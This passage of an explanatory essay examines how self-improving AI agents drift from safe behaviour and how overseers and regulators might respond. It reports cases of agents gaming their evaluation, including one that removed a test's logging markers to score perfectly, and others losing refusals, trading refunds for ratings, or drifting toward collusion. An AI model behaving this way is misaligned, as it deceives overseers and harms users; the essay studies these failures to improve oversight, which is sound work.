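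Selection among edits can make the test result become invalid much sooner. Suppose each edit has a 0.5 per cent chance of weakening refusals, and the loop tries ten edits for each one it keeps. Suppose also that any edit that weakens refusals scores highest, because the agent then completes more tasks. The kept edit weakens refusals whenever at least one of the ten does, which happens about 4.9 per cent of the time. After only 20 accepted edits, the chance that the test result still holds falls to 37 per cent. An overseer who counted accepted edits would notice nothing unusual, because only the number of edits tried has increased.

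### When the evaluator has the wrong target

Lo and Zhao prove a general result about searching harder for the wrong thing. Suppose an agent in their model does best by picking one of its two actions 60 per cent of the time, but the evaluator favours variants that come close to 55 per cent. Search and learning then both move the agent towards 55 per cent. In the long run, the error that the evaluator measures shrinks exactly as fast as it would with the right target, and trying more variants shrinks it faster. But an agent that starts at 40 per cent will always lose more growth per generation than

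R = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.55) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5 per cent. More search brings the agent to this point sooner but cannot take it any further. If the evaluator aimed at 30 per cent instead, the agent's real loss would more than double while its score kept improving.

Natural selection can still correct the population, because lineages in the model reproduce according to their real success, not their score. The correction is slow, with the population's remaining loss eventually shrinking at a rate of 2R per generation, or about 1 per cent in the first example. If one individual in 10,000 already behaves correctly, its lineage needs about 1,800 generations to become half the population. Smaller errors in the target take longer to correct, because they give the correct lineage a smaller advantage. With a target of 50 per cent, which is a larger error, the correct lineage would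 need only about 450 generations. By comparison, with the settings of Lo and Zhao's main simulations, the misdirected agents close most of the gap to the wrong target in about six generations.

This correction works only if some lineage already has the right behaviour and real results determine which lineages grow. A self-improvement loop may not meet these conditions. If the flawed evaluator also picks the parents, the error lasts until somebody changes the evaluator. Lo and Zhao give the example of an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the logging markers the test relied on. They recommend testing improvements independently before a system keeps them.

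### Measured drift in agents that update themselves

Researchers have measured how behaviour shifts as agents update themselves, but not in experiments where the rate of change could evolve. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work on ordinary programming problems for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 per cent before this to 54.4 per cent with the saved strategies in its prompt. An estimate of 0.5 per cent risk per edit may be far too low for updates like these.

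The same researchers used an automatic method to improve another agent's workflow on harmless coding tasks for 20 rounds. The agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The improved workflow made three separate attempts at each task and then chose one. The selection step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a malicious request could also be the most harmful. The evaluator had scored only coding performance, so nothing in the process counted against the change.

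Drift can be gradual or sudden. When Shao and colleagues trained language models on tasks the models had generated themselves, safety scores declined steadily over 200 steps. But the safety of a customer-service agent that learned from past conversations stayed stable for dozens of simulated conversations, then collapsed at round 60. In the preceding ten rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it went on to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The researchers tested this agent on only ten queries at a time, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Still, assuming a steady decay like the one in the opening example would not have predicted the collapse.

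*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied whether success on easy problems would lead agents to give up a useful habit. The agents solved mathematics problems either directly, with a deduction of 0.2 points, or with a coding tool, with a deduction of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one, so the tool was worth using on a hard problem if it raised the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. The agents worked through rounds of easy problems, kept a record of the results in their prompts, and then tried hard ones. The researchers had trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to use the tool, one on pairs of better and worse responses and the other with rewards.

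| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before and after five rounds | Accuracy on hard problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45% → 25% | 55% → 50% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on response pairs | 59% → 29% | 62% → 49% |
| Qwen3-4B trained with rewards | 57% → 17% | 59% → 45% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% → 47% | 33% → 26% |

The extra training improved tool use and accuracy at first, but five rounds of easy problems more than cancelled the gain in accuracy. Accuracy went up and down between rounds, so the smaller declines could be noise. The fall in tool use among the Qwen models is too large to dismiss as noise.

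Han and colleagues also had eight agents repeatedly decide whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20 per cent if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20 per cent if too few did. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. Training had made the agents reluctant to collude, but they could see the results of earlier rounds. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion rose over three rounds, in one run from five agents to seven and then to all eight. When six or eight were needed, collusion often fell almost to zero. The same agents could therefore drift towards or away from the behaviour their developers wanted, depending on what happened in the early rounds, and testing a single agent before deployment would not have shown which way they would drift.

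These experiments mostly compare an agent with its earlier self. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each self-updating personal assistant with one that could not update. The assistants handled a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. After several ordinary tasks, the researchers switched off updating and tested both assistants for failures such as disclosing private details to the wrong person. The self-updating assistants failed 316 of 720 tests, and the others failed none.

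That contrast exaggerates the difference, because Das and colleagues had rewritten the tests to find cases where only the self-updating assistant failed. A fairer comparison covers all 3,435 tests they tried, of which the self-updating assistants failed 32 per cent and the others 24 per cent. Only the self-updating assistant failed in 514 tests, and only the other one failed in 242. Self-updating therefore seems to make failures more common, but many of the failures would have happened without it. Because these tests also came from a search for failures, the results do not show how often failures would occur in ordinary use.

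### If change stops or settles in one part

If a system settles into exact copying, the opening calculation no longer applies. A test result for one copy holds for all the others while they run under the conditions the test covered, but any fault the test missed is in every copy. Suppose each design that passes the test has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault the test missed. Among 1,000 independently developed agents, about ten would have such a fault. Among 1,000 exact copies, there is a 99 per cent chance that none has one and a 1 per cent chance that all do. The expected number is the same, but overseers of exact copies have to plan for a small chance that the whole population fails at once.

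Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, recommend accepting this risk deliberately. They wrote about machines that would build copies of themselves atom by atom, and considered the ability to evolve undesirable in such machines. Without imperfect copying, they argue, selection can make one design more common than another but can never produce a new one. They propose several ways to remove the imperfection:

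- The machine copies its instructions exactly, and a checksum, a number calculated from those instructions, stops construction if anything has changed.
- Machines never exchange or mix designs, because such mixing helps natural organisms evolve.
- The design is brittle, so that small random changes produce a machine that does not work.
- The machine has little ability to learn from its surroundings or to accept new programs.

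Software engineers could apply most of this directly. A computer can calculate a program's checksum before every run, but the checksum has to be stored where the program cannot edit it. A single error could switch off a check, just as a single error was enough to switch off mutation in Hintze's experiments. Brittleness gives less protection in software, because a language model can make coordinated changes to many parts of a program, which random damage almost never does.

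Freitas and Merkle also warn that errors can be inherited even if the instructions never change. They quote Chris Phoenix's example of a robot arm with a construction error that makes it build other arms with the same error. An AI agent's saved memories could also pass on errors. In Han and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the models' weights stayed the same, but the record of earlier problems was enough to change what the agents did. A guarantee of exact copying therefore has to cover everything that passes from one version to the next, including memories and saved skills.

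The main drawback of a design that cannot evolve is that it cannot improve itself, so people have to find its faults, write a new version and replace every copy. That may be acceptable for a program that needs to spread widely and do one job, but it would defeat the purpose of a self-improving agent.

Change is harder to oversee when it is concentrated in one part of a system, even if the average rate is the same. Consider an agent with 200 files that edits one file per generation. If every file is equally likely to be edited, the file containing its safety instructions has a 95 per cent chance of being untouched after ten generations. If each edit has a 50 per cent chance of going to that file, the chance that it is untouched is about one in 1,000. The average number of edits per file is the same in both cases, so an overseer needs separate counts for each part of the system.

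Where the change occurs also affects what kind of failure to expect. Das and colleagues let each assistant change only one of three parts: its standing instructions, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills. In the searched-for cases, assistants that changed their tools and skills failed 56 per cent of tests, compared with 39 per cent for standing instructions and 37 per cent for memory. One assistant wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request instead of by default, which exposed every later task that used the tool to the same mistake.

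### What overseers can do

Engineers can keep the editing instructions, the tests and the logs outside the files that an agent may edit. Then an agent cannot remove the markers a test relies on, and no version can pass on an instruction to edit more boldly. But this also slows progress in editing skill, which accounted for nearly all the benefit that carried over to a new task in *Hyperagents*. External tests can also become outdated, and a lineage can become good at passing them without having the property they are meant to measure. Overseers therefore need new test questions that were not used to choose versions.

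A cap on accepted edits keeps a test result valid for longer, but agents can respond by packing more changes into each edit, which makes edits harder to review. Limiting the size of edits helps only partly, because size is a poor guide to an edit's effect. The cap should also cover the number of candidates tried. Otherwise a loop could stay within its edit limit while selecting more and more strongly for whatever raises the score. Logging every change takes little computing time, but logs are useful only if people or reliable programs examine them.

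Overseers can retest after a set number of edits instead of a set number of weeks. If each edit has a 0.5 per cent chance of invalidating the last test result, retesting every 21 edits keeps the chance that the result still holds at 90 per cent or more. An agent that edits ten times as often needs ten times as many tests. If a full test takes as much computing time as 20 edits, this schedule roughly doubles the loop's total computing time. A test of 500 tasks also has a 61 per cent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 tasks. It makes sense to retest immediately after any edit to a sensitive part, because behaviour can collapse suddenly.

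Checking each saved skill may take less computation than retesting the whole agent. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that carried only a library of skills from one task to the next. The agents received malicious tasks mixed with related harmless ones, followed by three harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 of those combinations caused harm in the new session. The researchers then gave one agent a program that removed unsafe steps when the agent saved a skill, and ranked skills by risk as well as usefulness when the agent looked for one to reuse. Harm in the new session fell from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent.

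This protection made the agent less useful in the new session, because some repairs removed steps that harmless tasks needed. A second version tested repaired skills on harmless tasks before accepting them. It kept usefulness within 1.3 percentage points of the unprotected agent and cut harm by 16 points. Nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence were deliberately malicious, so the results show how well the checks work under attack but give little evidence of how often ordinary use produces unsafe skills.

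Telling an agent to be careful helps less. When Shao and colleagues instructed their coding agent to treat its saved strategies as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4 per cent.

Overseers can also monitor an agent's written reasoning. Das and colleagues built a monitor that caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs from one model and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 per cent of the harmful outputs when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55 per cent when it had changed its tools, the kind of change that caused the most failures. A faulty tool can do harm even when the agent's reasoning for using it looks harmless, so overseers who rely on the monitor would need to inspect new tools separately.

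If other safeguards fail, an archive makes it easy to restore an earlier version of an agent. But someone must first find the edit that introduced the fault, and restoring the version before it discards every useful edit since. If tests run every 20 edits, a newly discovered fault will be about ten edits old on average. Restoring one agent also doesn't fix other lineages that have copied the faulty skill, or undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair the descendants of a bad update, or on whether repairs last once an agent starts updating itself again. Restoring old versions is a sensible precaution, but nobody has yet shown that it works reliably when lineages share what they learn.

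### How the law treats systems that keep changing

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to assess whether a system meets the Act's requirements before they put it on the market. The think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a later change requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

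The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Their changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed and documented them, and kept them within the limits of the original risk assessment. These rules do not apply yet. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, systems classified as high-risk by their use must comply by 2 December 2027, and those covered by product-safety law by 2 August 2028. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

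The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes when it applies to market a device. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. Changes outside the plan may still need a new application, and the guidance explains when (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

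Both schemes suit a system that retrains on new data of a familiar kind much better than an agent that thinks of its own edits, because a provider cannot list changes that nobody has thought of yet. The provider could instead specify which files may change, which tests every new version must pass, and how much performance may change. It is unclear whether regulators would accept such limits in place of a description of the changes. If they did not, an agent whose rate of change was rising would constantly need new assessments. If they accepted very broad limits, they would learn little about later versions from the initial assessment.

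Limits also have to use the version the regulator originally assessed as their baseline. If a rule allows each update to lower accuracy by up to 0.1 percentage points from the previous version, 50 updates could lower it by five points without breaking the rule.

A system can also become riskier without changing. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second program uses the estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first program's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, and its accuracy improves. The other two now receive estimates that mean something slightly different from the ones their providers tested them with, so they may perform worse even though their own code hasn't changed. The update would probably not count as a substantial modification of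 any of the three programs.

General-purpose agents fit the European rules least well, because they usually have no initial assessment to compare a new version with. A company that adapts one to screen job applicants becomes responsible for a high-risk system. But CERRE points out that an agent with access to a company's files and tools might start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned it, and the Act does not make clear who would then be responsible.
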